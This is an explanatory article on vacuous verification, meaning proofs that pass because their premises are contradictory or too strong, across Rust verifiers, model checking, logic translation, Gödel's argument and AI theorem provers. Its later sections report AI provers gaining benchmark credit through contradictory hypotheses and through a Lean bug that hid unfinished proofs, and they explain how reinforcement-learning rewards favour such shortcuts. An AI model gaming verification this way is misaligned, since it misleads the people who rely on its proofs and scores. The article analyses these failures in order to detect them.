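In Kani, a verifier for Rust, programmers can write `kani::cover!(condition)` to check whether at least one run reaches that point with the condition true. Kani treats this roughly as an assertion that the condition is false and looks for a run that violates it. If it finds one, the user can extract concrete input values, which show that the assumptions up to that point are satisfiable. If Kani proves that no such run exists, the assumptions exclude that case.

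This can reveal assumptions that are too strong without being contradictory. In an example from Kani (2023), a function generates arrays of five numbers. The last number in every slice (a run of neighbouring entries) should be at least the sum of the slice's other numbers. The programmer writes a harness, a small function that sets up inputs for the verifier, and uses code like the following to choose an arbitrary slice.

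```
let first: usize = kani::any();
let stop: usize = kani::any();
kani::assume(first <= stop && stop < arr.len());
&arr[first..stop]
```

In Rust, the range `first..stop` ends just before `stop`. Because `stop` is at most 4, the slice never includes the last entry, at position 4. The array [5, 8, 20, 57, 70] violates the requirement, since 20 + 57 is 77. Kani still reports success, because every slice that reveals the problem includes the 70.

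A smoke test would find nothing here, since many runs reach the assertion. The programmer added two cover checks, one for an empty slice and one for a slice as long as the array. Kani found an empty slice and proved that a full-length one was impossible. The first attempted repair included the entry at `stop` in the slice. This made a full-length slice possible, but the other cover check showed that an empty one was now impossible. Keeping the original range and changing `stop < arr.len()` to `stop <= arr.len()` allows both, and Kani then rejects the bad array.

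Cover checks test only the conditions that someone thought to write them for, and their results are easy to overlook. The sample report in Kani's *Verification results* ends with "SUCCESSFUL" although it lists 0 of 1 cover properties as satisfied, so an automatic build has to check the cover results separately. Kani marks many unreachable assertions without any cover check, including 41 of the 786 checks in that report.

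Certora's verifier checks rules, which combine assumptions (`require`), calls to a smart contract and assertions. According to Certora's *Vacuity*, the verifier marks a rule with contradictory assumptions as verified unless the user turns on the sanity checks. The option `--rule_sanity basic` removes the rule's own assertions and tests whether any run reaches the end. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* includes a rule, slightly adapted here, that fails this test although it has no visible contradiction.

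```
require amount > 0 && balanceOf(receiver) == 0;
deposit(e, amount);
transfer(e, receiver, amount);
assert balanceOf(receiver) != 0;
```

The variable `e` holds the details of a transaction, including the amount of money the caller sends. `deposit` aborts if that amount is 0, and `transfer` aborts if it is not 0. Both calls use the same `e`, so one of them always aborts and no run reaches the assertion. Giving each call its own transaction variable would remove this conflict.

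The advanced mode also examines implications inside assertions. If x is an unsigned integer, the assertion "if x < 0 then x ≥ 5" passes because x can never be negative. The basic check accepts a rule with this assertion because runs reach the assertion, but the advanced check reports that x < 0 is always false. Certora recommends starting with the basic mode because the advanced mode also flags some correct rules. Neither mode shows that a rule covers all the cases its author intended. The basic check needs only one run that reaches the end, so it would have accepted the slices in the Kani example.

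### Requests that never occur

Hardware engineers met the same problem in the 1990s. A model checker takes a finite description of a system, such as a circuit, and determines whether a property holds in every possible run. A typical property is that every request eventually receives an answer. If the engineer describes the circuit's surroundings so that no request can occur, the property holds and the checker reports a pass, even if the circuit would never answer a request.

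Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM published a method for detecting such passes in 1997. They call a pass vacuous if some part of the property makes no difference to the result. To test a part, they replace it with `true` or `false`, whichever makes the property harder to satisfy, and run the checker again. In the example, "receives an answer" becomes `false`.

1. Whenever there is a request, an answer eventually follows. (The original property.)
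2. Whenever there is a request, `false` eventually follows. (The test.)

`false` is never true, so line 2 holds only if no request ever occurs. If the checker accepts line 2, the original pass was vacuous, and any other guarantee about requests would also have passed. If the checker rejects line 2, it produces a run that contains a request. The original property holds in every run, so that request is answered, and the run gives the engineer an example in which the property holds non-vacuously.

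One can test the other half by replacing "there is a request" with `true`, so that the property requires answers to keep coming with or without requests. A circuit that sends answers all the time passes both this version and the original. Requests can occur in such a circuit, so the premise is satisfiable, but passing doesn't show that the circuit responds to them.

Beer and colleagues reported that, in their experience, about 20% of properties passed vacuously during the first verification runs of a new hardware design. Every vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the property or the description of the environment. The figure covers only first runs at one company in the 1990s, before engineers had corrected their specifications, so it doesn't show how common the fault is in finished projects.

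### When an AI system writes the specification

An AI system that writes both a program and its contract can pass verification by including an impossible precondition, whether by accident or because training rewarded successful verification. *Algebraic World Model* tests a related case, in which AI agents infer the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it, write those rules in Lean, and prove from them that a level cannot be won within a given number of actions.

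In October 2026 the researchers planted errors in three of these models and compared two ways of checking the results. One was a Python program that checks certificates, the numerical data behind each proof. The other was Lean together with a separate audit of the theorem statements.

| Planted error | Found by the Python checker | Found by Lean and the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid certificate | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
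| Python and Lean models disagree | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Reversed bound | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Vacuous theorem | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Wrong rule in the model | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Wrong goal or version of the model | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The audit caught the vacuous theorems, which Lean's kernel did not detect. Six planted cases are too few to estimate how often the audit would miss one. Neither method caught the 18 wrong rules, because a proof can be valid and its premises satisfiable even when the rules don't describe the game correctly.

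Wrong rules also occurred without anyone planting them. In the main experiment, agents using Claude Opus 5.5 produced a valid Lean proof in each of six runs, but two of the proofs assumed rules that were too strict. One agent had not discovered that a block collects fuel by growing over it, so it proved that winning takes at least 20 units, when the true minimum is 19. The agent was still right that the level could not be won, because the budget was 18. On another level, the proved minimum was 47 and the true minimum was 36.

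Excluding legal moves from a model always makes an impossibility theorem easier to prove. In a model with no legal moves, every unfinished level is provably unwinnable. Such a model has satisfiable premises and a starting state, so it would pass a vacuity check. The agents' instructions include a warning about models that are stricter than the game and a request to state every unproved premise as an explicit hypothesis.

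The two faulty models were discovered because the researchers knew the true minimum costs and told the agents that a lower-cost win existed. Both agents then found the wrong rule and proved a correct bound. In a further test, the researchers gave Claude game models that each contained one wrong rule and asked it to find a move on which the model differs from the game. Claude succeeded in 17 of 63 runs when given the rules and the evidence for them, and in 32 of 63 when also given a list of the rules that the proof used.

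## Arguments translated from ordinary language

Before a prover can check a policy, contract or philosophical argument written in ordinary language, somebody has to translate it into logic. AI systems now do this, and a single misread sentence can produce a contradiction that the author never wrote.

Researchers test these systems on short puzzles, each with a list of premises and a claim. The correct answer is TRUE if the claim follows from the premises, FALSE if its negation follows, and UNCERTAIN if neither does. A common procedure has three steps.

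1. A language model translates the premises and the claim into first-order logic.
2. A prover tries to prove the claim. If it succeeds, the answer is TRUE.
3. If it fails, the prover tries to prove the negation of the claim. The answer is FALSE if this succeeds and UNCERTAIN if it doesn't.

Suppose the translated premises are that every member may vote, that Leo is a member, and that Leo may not vote. These premises contradict each other, so both "Leo is a dentist" and "Leo is not a dentist" follow from them. Whichever is the claim, the prover succeeds at step 2 and the system answers TRUE. If the system tried to prove the negation first, it would answer FALSE for every claim.

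A translation that is too weak does less harm than a contradictory one. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann, 2025) describes translations that use separate predicates for "dog" and "cute dog" with no premise connecting them. The prover then cannot conclude that a cute dog is a dog, so it often answers UNCERTAIN. Contradictory premises lead to a definite answer with a valid proof.

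Bansal and her coauthors had the model translate each problem ten times and took a majority vote on the answers. Voting helps if the model introduces contradictions only occasionally, but not if it misreads the same phrase every time. In preliminary tests, the team also sent the prover's error messages back to the model. More of the translations then ran, but accuracy fell because more of them had the wrong meaning. Error messages don't help with contradictory premises, because a prover accepts such premises without reporting an error.

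### Sixty-nine answers from contradictory premises

In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) counted how often contradictory premises decided the answer. In their system, a language model first reasons step by step in English and gives its own answer. The prover Prover9 then checks each step separately against the premises the model cited for it. If the model's answer was UNCERTAIN, a repair stage combines the original premises with the steps that passed, then tries to prove the claim and, if that fails, its negation.

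The experiment ran five language models on 817 problems, for a total of 4,085 runs. Repair changed 378 answers from UNCERTAIN to TRUE or FALSE, and 326 of the new answers were correct. On ProverQA, the collection with the longest chains of reasoning, repair raised average accuracy from 65.0% to 78.8%. Canoğlu and Qara then used the solver Z3 to check whether the premises behind the new answers were satisfiable.

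| Premises behind the new answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 28 | 41 |
| All other cases | 298 | 11 |

Contradictory premises therefore account for 41 of the 52 wrong answers. The system answered TRUE in all 69 cases in the first row because it tries the claim before its negation. The correct answer was TRUE in 28 of them, FALSE in 28 and UNCERTAIN in 13. If the system had tried the negation first and found the same contradictions, it would have answered FALSE 69 times and again been right 28 times.

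One remedy is to keep the answer UNCERTAIN whenever the premises are inconsistent. On ProverQA, this would raise the share of correct answers among those changed by repair from 78.4% to 96.4%. But overall accuracy would fall by 1.5 percentage points, because the system would lose 27 answers that were right by luck and regain only 11 correct answers of UNCERTAIN, a net loss of 16 in 1,050 runs. A system that doesn't check its premises would therefore score slightly higher on a benchmark that counts only final answers. The check is still worthwhile for a user who relies on the proofs, because the inconsistent premises behind those 27 answers could equally well have been used to prove the opposite.

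Canoğlu and Qara also tested a simpler system that translates the whole problem at once and always tries to prove both the claim and its negation. It answers TRUE or FALSE only if it proves exactly one of them. When it proves both, it answers UNCERTAIN. This is safer than answering TRUE, but a user cannot tell whether the premises contradicted each other or were too weak to settle the claim.

### How the contradictions arose

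In 56 of the 69 cases, all from ProverQA, the translations of the original premises already conflicted. In 17 of those, the translator had treated "either ... or" as allowing both alternatives, but in the program-generated puzzles it meant exactly one.

In the other 13 cases, the conflict came from a step that the language model had added. Several of these steps were comments on the reasoning, such as "Cannot conclude Charlie is nice". This comment is about what the premises prove, which first-order premises about Charlie cannot express. The translator turned it into the negation of a tautology, a formula like "it is false that Charlie is either nice or not nice". Such a formula can never be true, so adding it to any set of premises makes the set inconsistent.

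A step that follows from consistent premises cannot make them inconsistent, but a step in this system can, because the prover checks each step only against the statements cited for it, and those may include an earlier step that failed its own check. A sentence's meaning may also change when the system translates the text again for repair.

The check on individual steps still prevents many errors. When Canoğlu and Qara let repair use every step the model had proposed, it turned 89 correct UNCERTAIN answers into wrong ones, up from 19. In 72 of those 89 cases, the premises included at least one step that had failed the check.

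### Michelle and "either ... or"

One of their examples has 35 premises about a woman named Michelle, and the claim to be tested is that she is creative. The correct answer is FALSE. The language model, GPT-5 Nano, stopped after three steps and answered UNCERTAIN, and repair changed this answer to TRUE. The contradiction involves the following nine premises, slightly shortened.

1. Michelle pursues her passions.
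2. If she pursues her passions, she is open-minded.
3. She is curious or explores new ideas.
4. She does not explore new ideas.
5. If she is open-minded, she is either curious or able to find unique solutions, but not both.
6. She embraces uncertainty.
7. If she either embraces uncertainty or thinks outside the box, but not both, she can find unique solutions.
8. Everyone who either thinks outside the box or brings joy to adults can express themselves.
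9. She cannot express herself.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that Michelle is open-minded, and premises 3 and 4 imply that she is curious. By premise 5, she therefore cannot find unique solutions. The condition in premise 7 must then be false, so she does either both or neither of the two things it mentions. Since she embraces uncertainty, she must also think outside the box.

What follows from premise 8 depends on the meaning of "either ... or".

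| Thinks outside the box | Brings joy to adults | At least one | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| no | yes | yes | yes |
| no | no | no | no |

The translator chose the reading "at least one", under which premise 8 applies to Michelle because she thinks outside the box. It follows that she can express herself, which contradicts premise 9. The nine premises then form a minimal inconsistent subset.

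If "either ... or" means "exactly one", premise 9 implies that the condition in premise 8 is false for Michelle. Since she thinks outside the box, she must also bring joy to adults, and there is no contradiction. Other premises imply that she inspires children, and that if she were creative she would either inspire children or bring joy to adults, but not both. So she is not creative, and the answer is FALSE.

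As a plain statement, "at least one" is weaker than "exactly one" because it is also true when both alternatives are true. Inside an "if" clause, it makes the premise stronger because the condition holds in more cases. If "either ... or" means "exactly one", misreading it as "at least one" can only lose conclusions in a plain statement, but can create a contradiction in a condition. A reviewer should therefore check the conditions first.

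The translator's inclusive reading of premise 8 was reasonable, because premises 5 and 7 include the words "but not both" and premise 8 doesn't. If a notice invites everyone who speaks either French or German to apply, most people would expect it to include those who speak both. The best evidence for the exclusive reading is that the inclusive one leads to a contradiction.

### Testing both sides and then the premises

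A system can detect such a contradiction by testing both the claim and its negation. Ganguly and colleagues trained Sequent-Prover models that write input for Z3 over several turns. They describe one that uses Z3 to check whether the premises can be true together with the claim, and then whether they can be true together with its negation.

| Premises with the claim | Premises with its negation | Result |
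|---|---|---|
| `sat` | `unsat` | the claim follows |
| `unsat` | `sat` | the negation follows |
| `sat` | `sat` | neither follows |
| `unsat` | `unsat` | the premises are inconsistent |

One example puzzle has twelve facts and twelve rules about seven people, and the claim is that one of them is huge. Z3 returned `unsat` when the premises were combined with the claim and again when they were combined with its negation. The model, which has only 4 billion parameters, then tested the premises alone, got `unsat` again and reported that they contradict each other. Before its training, the same model spent ten turns on the puzzle and kept making the same kinds of syntax error.

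Two `unsat` results imply that the premises conflict, but the language model writes a new program for each test and may accidentally change a premise, so the extra test confirms that the premises themselves conflict.

In another example, the model introduced the contradiction itself. The question was whether an animal called Rockie is a turtle, given premises that allow Rockie to be a rabbit or a squirrel. Z3 returned `sat` for both the claim and its negation, so the answer was UNCERTAIN. Instead of giving that answer, the model added unstated assumptions that no animal belongs to more than one of these kinds. Later both tests returned `unsat`, as did a test of the premises and added assumptions alone. The model removed its assumptions, repeated the first two tests and answered UNCERTAIN. Before training, it had added similar assumptions and wrongly answered FALSE.

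Ganguly and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate what their models had learned. They do not report how often the models recognise inconsistent premises, and the overall accuracy figures do not measure this skill separately.

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, a commercial service, also treat contradictory input as a separate result. They compare a chatbot's answer with logical rules drawn from a customer's policy document. Besides "valid", "invalid" and "satisfiable", a finding can be "impossible", meaning that the premises conflict with each other or with the rules, or that the rules conflict with each other. The finding can list the rules involved. Suppose a policy defines part-time staff as those working under 30 hours a week, and an employee writes, "I am part-time and work 38 hours. Can I join the pension plan?" Without the "impossible" result, a checker could approve either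 a yes or a no.

### Gödel's ontological argument

Contradictory premises occur in serious philosophical work as well as in the artificial puzzles in these tests. In 1970 the logician Kurt Gödel set out an argument that a God-like being necessarily exists. It uses modal logic, in which a statement is possible if it is true in at least one possible world and necessary if it is true in all of them. The argument became well known, but *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, 2016) reports that nobody noticed the inconsistency in its axioms until the automatic prover Leo-II found it in 2013.

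Gödel takes the notion of a "positive" property as basic and defines a God-like being as one that has every positive property. The contradiction follows from only three axioms and two other definitions, without using this one.

- **Axiom.** A property and its negation are never both positive.
- **Axiom.** If a positive property necessarily implies another property, then the other property is positive too.
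- **Definition.** A property is an essence of x if it necessarily implies every property that x has.
- **Definition.** x has necessary existence if, for each essence of x, every possible world contains something with that essence.
- **Axiom.** Necessary existence is positive.

The first step is to show that for every positive property, some possible world contains something that has it. Suppose F is positive but nothing in any possible world has F. Then "everything with F also lacks F" is vacuously true in every world, so F necessarily implies its own negation. By the second axiom, the negation of F is also positive, which contradicts the first axiom.

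Necessary existence is positive, so some possible world contains something, x, that has it. Nothing can be different from itself, so the property of being different from oneself vacuously implies every other property, including all those of x. It is therefore an essence of x by Gödel's definition. Since x has necessary existence, every possible world must contain something that is different from itself, which is impossible.

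Lean can check the last part of the argument. In the code below, `h` is the hypothesis that something in some world has necessary existence. `F` is a possible essence, and `G` stands for the properties that `F` must imply.

```
example (World Thing : Type)
    (h : ∃ (w : World) (x : Thing), ∀ F : World → Thing → Prop,
      (∀ G : World → Thing → Prop, G w x → ∀ v y, F v y → G v y) →
      ∀ v, ∃ y, F v y) : False :=
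  let ⟨w, _, ne⟩ := h
  let ⟨_, hy⟩ := ne (fun _ _ => False) (fun _ _ _ _ no => no.elim) w
  hy
```

The proof takes F to be `False`, a property that nothing has in any world. The term `no.elim` shows that this property implies all others, and `ne` then produces an object that has it.

The final version of the argument is short enough to check by hand. Leo-II's original output was much harder to follow, and Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report that understanding and verifying it took a long time.

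The logician Dana Scott had already written a version of the argument without this fault, apparently without knowing about the fault. Benzmüller (2022), in *Odifreddi*, a mailing-list discussion of the proof, attributes the difference to a slight change in the definition of essence. Scott requires that a thing have any property that is its essence. Nothing is different from itself, so being different from itself is no longer an essence of anything, and the derivation fails.

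Scott's axioms have a model, and the model finder Nitpick can produce one. The simplest model has one possible world containing one thing, and a property is positive exactly when that thing has it. A property and its negation are therefore never both positive, and whatever a positive property implies is also positive. The thing has every positive property, so it is God-like, and being God-like is itself positive. The thing has each of its essences, and there is only one world, so every world contains something with that essence. The thing therefore has necessary existence, which makes necessary existence positive.

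The model shows that Scott's premises are consistent, not that they are true of the actual world. As Benzmüller notes in *Odifreddi*, Scott's version also implies "modal collapse", where everything true is necessarily true. If it rained in Vienna this morning, for example, it had to rain. Many philosophers reject this consequence, and Melvin Fitting proposed a version that avoids it, as did Anderson and Gettings.

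In the same discussion, Timothy Chow called the inconsistency a minor bug that is easy to fix. Benzmüller replied that he knew of no earlier report of it. The fix adds one condition to a definition. Without that condition, the 1970 axioms prove both that God exists and that God does not exist.

### Whose contradiction it is

When a checker finds a contradiction, someone has to work out whether it was in the original argument or came from the translation. The best way is to find a minimal inconsistent subset of the premises and read the original sentences those premises translate.

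If those sentences have a natural reading on which they can all be true, the translation is probably at fault, as in Michelle's case. Another common mistake is to leave out who said something. A report might contain the sentences "The engineer stated that the valve was open" and "The operator stated that it was closed". Both can be true, but if the translator leaves out the speakers, the premises become "The valve was open" and "The valve was closed", which contradict each other.

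If the sentences conflict on every reasonable reading, the contradiction is in the original argument. Gödel's axioms are an example, since a reader can follow the derivation of the contradiction directly from his definitions.

Sometimes the author introduces the contradiction deliberately in order to refute an assumption, as in this argument.

> Suppose the committee met on Friday. Every member attends every meeting, and Ruth is a member. But Ruth attended no meeting on Friday. So the committee did not meet on Friday.

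The first sentence is a temporary assumption that the author later rejects. If a translator lists it as a premise, the premises become inconsistent. Without it, they are satisfiable and imply that the committee did not meet on Friday. The word "suppose" clearly marks the assumption here, but authors often leave it out. If a minimal inconsistent subset contains a statement that the author later denies, the translator should check whether the premises are satisfiable without it.

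### Responses to a contradiction

If the translation is wrong, it should be corrected and the tests run again. The correction should be based on the original text, because almost any change can remove a contradiction. Deleting the premise that Michelle embraces uncertainty would make the other eight premises consistent, but nothing in the puzzle justifies the deletion.

If the contradiction is the author's own, the checker should return the conflicting sentences to the author, who can decide which one to give up.

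Sometimes nobody can resolve a contradiction among the premises, for example when a database combines reports from many sources. One option is then to reason from consistent subsets of the premises.

1. It left on Monday.
2. It left on Tuesday.
3. It did not leave on both days.
4. It weighed 2 kilograms.

The first three premises cannot all be true. Leaving out any one of them gives a consistent subset that cannot be made larger without contradiction, so there are three such subsets. A cautious reasoner accepts only what follows from each of these subsets, namely that the parcel weighed 2 kilograms and that it left on Monday or Tuesday.

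This method is sensitive to wording. If reports 1 and 4 were a single sentence, "It left on Monday and weighed 2 kilograms", the subset without that sentence would contain no information about the weight. The cautious reasoner could then no longer conclude the weight, even though nobody disputed it. The number of subsets can also grow quickly. Twenty independent conflicts, each between two premises, together produce over a million subsets.

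### Reasoning without explosion

Another option is to keep all the premises and use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not prove everything. Some of these logics allow a statement to be both true and false. Suppose P is such a statement and Q is only false. Then "P or Q" is true because P is true, and "not P" is true because P is also false, but Q is not true. The disjunctive syllogism, which infers Q from "P or Q" and "not P", is therefore invalid in such a logic, and the usual derivation of explosion fails at its last line.

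Relevant logics, which Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap did much to develop, block explosion for a different reason. In these logics, an implication can be a logical truth only if its two sides share some vocabulary. "Leo may vote and may not vote" has nothing to do with dentistry, so it cannot imply that Leo is a dentist. The standard relevant logics also give up the disjunctive syllogism.

*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) presents a paraconsistent reasoner that consults a language model. For each basic statement, the reasoner prompts the model separately on whether it can verify the statement and whether it can refute it. If the model answers yes to both, the reasoner records the statement as contradictory. If it answers no to both, the reasoner records a gap.

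The researchers tried the reasoner on 228 statements about medicines, including some deliberately false rules. One stated that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, are not addictive. From this and the fact that Valium is a benzodiazepine, the reasoner inferred that Valium is not addictive, and the language model, GPT-4o, refuted this. The reasoner stored the refutation beside the conclusion, and the contradiction did not spread. The reasoner derived 712 further statements and found 92 contradictions, including that all 25 opioids in the collection were both addictive and non-addictive. Undisputed conclusions, such as that ibuprofen relieves pain, remained usable.

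A classical prover given the same contradictory premises could have proved that every medicine is safe for every patient. But the experiment depends on GPT-4o's medical knowledge. If the model wrongly refuted a correct rule, the record would look the same, and a person would still have to decide whether the rule or the refutation was right. Allen and colleagues describe the example as deliberately artificial.

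Supporters of paraconsistent logic argue that explosion is a poor guide to reasoning. If two sections of a tax code conflict, no court concludes that every taxpayer owes a million euros. Careful people can also have good reasons for conflicting beliefs. In 1965 David Makinson described an author who has checked and believes every statement in a book, but admits in the preface that the book probably contains a mistake. The author's beliefs cannot all be true, yet each seems reasonable, and none of them is a reason to believe an unrelated claim. Some philosophers, including Graham Priest, go further and hold that a few contradictions are true. Their main example is the sentence "This sentence is not true", which seems to be true if it isn't and untrue if it is.

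The classical reply is that explosion concerns what follows from premises, and doesn't oblige anyone to believe the result. Someone who derives an absurd conclusion should reconsider the premises. Explosion also never leads from truth to falsehood, because contradictory premises are never all true. On this view, Makinson's author is very confident of each statement but less confident that all of them are true, and these attitudes do not conflict. The reply will not convince Priest, who rejects the assumption that contradictions are never true. It also does little to help someone who has to use a contradictory database before anyone can repair it.

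The disjunctive syllogism is hard to give up. People use it whenever they rule out one of two possibilities and conclude the other, and SAT solvers use it constantly to set B to true given "A or B" and "not A". Logics that define "if P then Q" as "not P or Q" also lose the step from P and "if P then Q" to Q, since it is the same inference. Many paraconsistent logicians therefore allow the disjunctive syllogism wherever the information is consistent, but a reasoner must then know, or assume, which parts are consistent.

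In the puzzle about Michelle, a paraconsistent logic would stop the prover from deriving every claim from the mistranslated premises, and so prevent the wrong answer of TRUE. But the argument for the correct answer, FALSE, uses disjunctive syllogism to infer that Michelle is curious from "she is curious or explores new ideas" and "she does not explore new ideas", so it fails in a logic without that rule. Classical logic gives the correct answer once someone corrects the translation of "either ... or" in premise 8.

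## How AI provers have used contradictory benchmark statements

Researchers usually compare AI provers by the share of theorems each one proves in a benchmark. If a benchmark theorem has contradictory hypotheses, a prover can get credit for proving it without solving the intended problem. The best-documented case is mathd_algebra_275, one of the 488 competition-style problems in miniF2F.

### An exponent that became 0

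In this problem, the fourth root of 11 raised to the power 3x − 3 equals 1/5, and the task is to find the fourth root of 11 raised to the power 6x + 2. The answer is 121/25. In the ProverBench discussion that Rute started, Thomas Zhu pointed out that a widely used Lean version of the problem has a one-line proof.

```
theorem mathd_algebra_275 (x : ℝ)
    (h : ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (3 * x - 3) = 1 / 5) :
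    ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (6 * x + 2) = 121 / 25 := by
  norm_num at h
```

Lean treats `1 / 5` as a real number because the other side of the equation is real. Nothing around `1 / 4` fixes its type, so Lean treats 1 and 4 as natural numbers and rounds the quotient down to 0. Since 11⁰ is 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1, `h` becomes 1 = 1/5. The command `norm_num` reduces `h` to `False`, which closes the goal. The conclusion becomes 1 = 121/25, which is also false, so any proof of the theorem must use the contradiction in `h`.

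Writing the exponent as `(1 / 4 : ℝ)` repairs the statement. Let y be the fourth root of 11, about 1.821. The hypothesis y^(3x − 3) = 1/5 then has exactly one solution, x = 1 − (4 log 5)/(3 log 11), which is about 0.105. The answer follows without computing x, because 6x + 2 = 2(3x − 3) + 8 and so y^(6x + 2) = (1/5)² · y⁸ = (1/5)² · 11² = 121/25.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which DeepSeek released in April 2025, proved the faulty version. According to Zhu, its proof used `exfalso`. Kimina-Prover, a competing model, did not find this proof, and neither company's team had noticed the error. Harmonic had already fixed the exponent in its own copy of miniF2F, but it had also divided the problems differently between training and testing. Rute said that few researchers wanted to use that copy because of the different division. Zhu sent a correction to the Kimina team, which adopted it on 1 May 2025.

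One problem has little effect on the overall score. DeepSeek released proofs for 217 of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, or 88.9%. Without the proof of mathd_algebra_275, the figure would be 216, or 88.5%.

### What the model may have learned

Zhu suggested that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 may have learned to recognise and exploit such errors during reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward for each accepted proof. Zhu based this suggestion on one proof that derives `False` from a faulty hypothesis. That proof does not show where the model learned the method or whether it would use it elsewhere.

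In this case, exploiting the error also looks much like ordinary work, because simplifying the hypotheses is a normal first step and here it finishes the proof. Nothing suggests that Kimina-Prover failed because it detected the contradiction and avoided using it.

A direct test would run the model on contradictory theorems and their repaired versions, before and after reinforcement learning. If training produced the habit, the success rate on the contradictory versions should rise more than general improvement would explain. Theorems with both an easy contradiction and an ordinary proof would be especially useful, because they would show which route the model takes more often. Zhu made the suggestion without such a comparison.

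There is better evidence that the model learned a different exploit. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a discussion started by Jiang (2025), Lean users examined the published proofs. Three proofs, one for miniF2F and two for the benchmark PutnamBench, relied on `apply?`, a command that searches the library for useful lemmas. If the search finds no complete proof, `apply?` fills the gap with a placeholder like `sorry`. In the old version of Lean that DeepSeek used, this and an error about type universes (the levels into which Lean sorts its types) could together suppress all warnings. Lean then appeared to report success, although the kernel had never accepted the theorem.

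Both PutnamBench proofs triggered the error with `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that converts the size of a set into a natural number. It has no obvious use in those problems, which concern matrices and polynomials. Zhu first called the combination a coincidence but withdrew that view after reproducing the bug. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of the prover, had not seen `apply?` in any of that version's proofs.

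This pattern fits a model that learned a trick from its reward, but the trick exploits a fault in proof checking, not contradictory premises. It was also rare, since only one of the 439 miniF2F proofs in DeepSeek's release contained `apply?`.

### Why a vacuous proof earns the full reward

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) defines the basic reward for a submitted proof as 1 if it passes Lean and 0 otherwise. The proof of mathd_algebra_275 passes, so it gets 1, the same as a proof of the repaired theorem. The paper also scores individual tactics, but this would not fix the problem, because each step from a contradictory hypothesis to `False` is valid too.

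Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, has a model attempt the same theorem several times and updates the model based on how the attempts' rewards compare. The training program scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of 32 attempts at mathd_algebra_275 derives `False` and the other 31 fail, the successful attempt gets a positive score and the others get negative scores.

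- The average reward is 1/32, and the standard deviation is about 0.174.
- The successful attempt scores (1 − 1/32)/0.174, or about 5.6.
- Each failed attempt scores about −0.18.

Training then makes the steps of the successful attempt more likely. A correct proof of a meaningful theorem would also score 5.6 if the success rate were the same. If a theorem has both an easy contradiction and a difficult ordinary proof, most successful attempts will probably use the contradiction, so training will mostly reinforce that approach.

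Some methods of selecting training problems remove false statements but keep vacuous ones. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a prover that the Chinese company Meituan trained only on problems the model solves on some attempts and fails on others. False statements drop out because they have no accepted proofs, but a vacuous theorem stays in if the model finds the contradiction on only some attempts. When Meituan's pipeline chooses among successful answers to a problem, it also favors shorter ones, and deriving a contradiction is often shorter than proving the intended result.

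Whether a model trained this way becomes good at exploiting contradictions depends on how many of its training theorems are vacuous and how easily it finds the contradictions in them. Hypothesis rejection removes the theorems whose contradictions are easiest to find before training begins. DeepSeek had used it for its first prover in 2024, and Rute was surprised that the company had not applied the same test to its own benchmark.

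### Later cases

A model also proved the periodic word problem in CombiBench by contradiction. ProverBench's custom axioms, such as the inconsistent one about T, created many more opportunities for such proofs. Rute warned that DeepSeek's model might have "solved" some of these problems vacuously, raising its score. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* reports that the largest version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 59.1% of ProverBench with 512 attempts per problem. Determining how many of those proofs used a contradiction would require inspecting them.

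In other projects, the provers' results helped people repair the statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a project in which Boris Alexeev used ChatGPT and the prover Aristotle to formalize solutions to about ten of Erdős's problems. The work exposed vacuous hypotheses and other mistakes. In Problem 480, for example, the formal statement required m ≠ 0 where it should have required n ≠ 0. A proof that uses a fault in the statement is therefore useful evidence of that fault, if someone reads the proof before counting it as a success.

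### What is known about the rate

The audits described here do not measure how many of a current prover's accepted proofs depend on contradictory hypotheses. The closest figure comes from translated puzzles, where Canoğlu and Qara found inconsistent premises behind 69 of the 378 answers that a repair stage had changed. This rate is weak evidence about Lean benchmarks because the puzzles have long lists of premises and the count covers only changed answers.

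*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) uses a test that catches many contradictory statements, along with some others. It takes a problem with one correct answer, puts different answers into the same Lean statement, and checks whether a prover can prove more than one version. If it can, something is wrong with the translation into Lean. In the faulty mathd_algebra_275, for example, the proof still works when 121/25 is replaced with 7.

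When the conclusion states that a fixed expression equals the answer, the two proofs show that the hypotheses contradict each other. If the expression equals both 121/25 and 7, then 121/25 = 7, which is false. Other conclusions can hold for two different answers even when the hypotheses are consistent. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives the example "there is an n such that n > 125 and n = 129", from a problem whose answer is 129. Replacing 129 with 130 produces another true statement.

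The test flagged 1.8% of the problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had translated, or about 11 of 626. This figure includes both kinds of fault and omits contradictions that the two provers in the experiment failed to find, so the true number of contradictory statements could be higher or lower. The paper also tested three smaller translation models with open weights. Two judges reviewed the flagged statements, and both called 187 of them, or 83.1%, unfaithful to the original problem. Both accepted 17, but changed their verdicts on all 17 after learning that Lean had accepted two different answers.

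Proofs can also be empty for other reasons. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge* examined 314 machine-translated statements that had accepted proofs and found that 22.9% were trivial identities of the form X = X. It estimated that only about 43% of the 314 expressed the original problem, based on 45 examples reviewed by one person. Neither figure measures how many statements had contradictory hypotheses.

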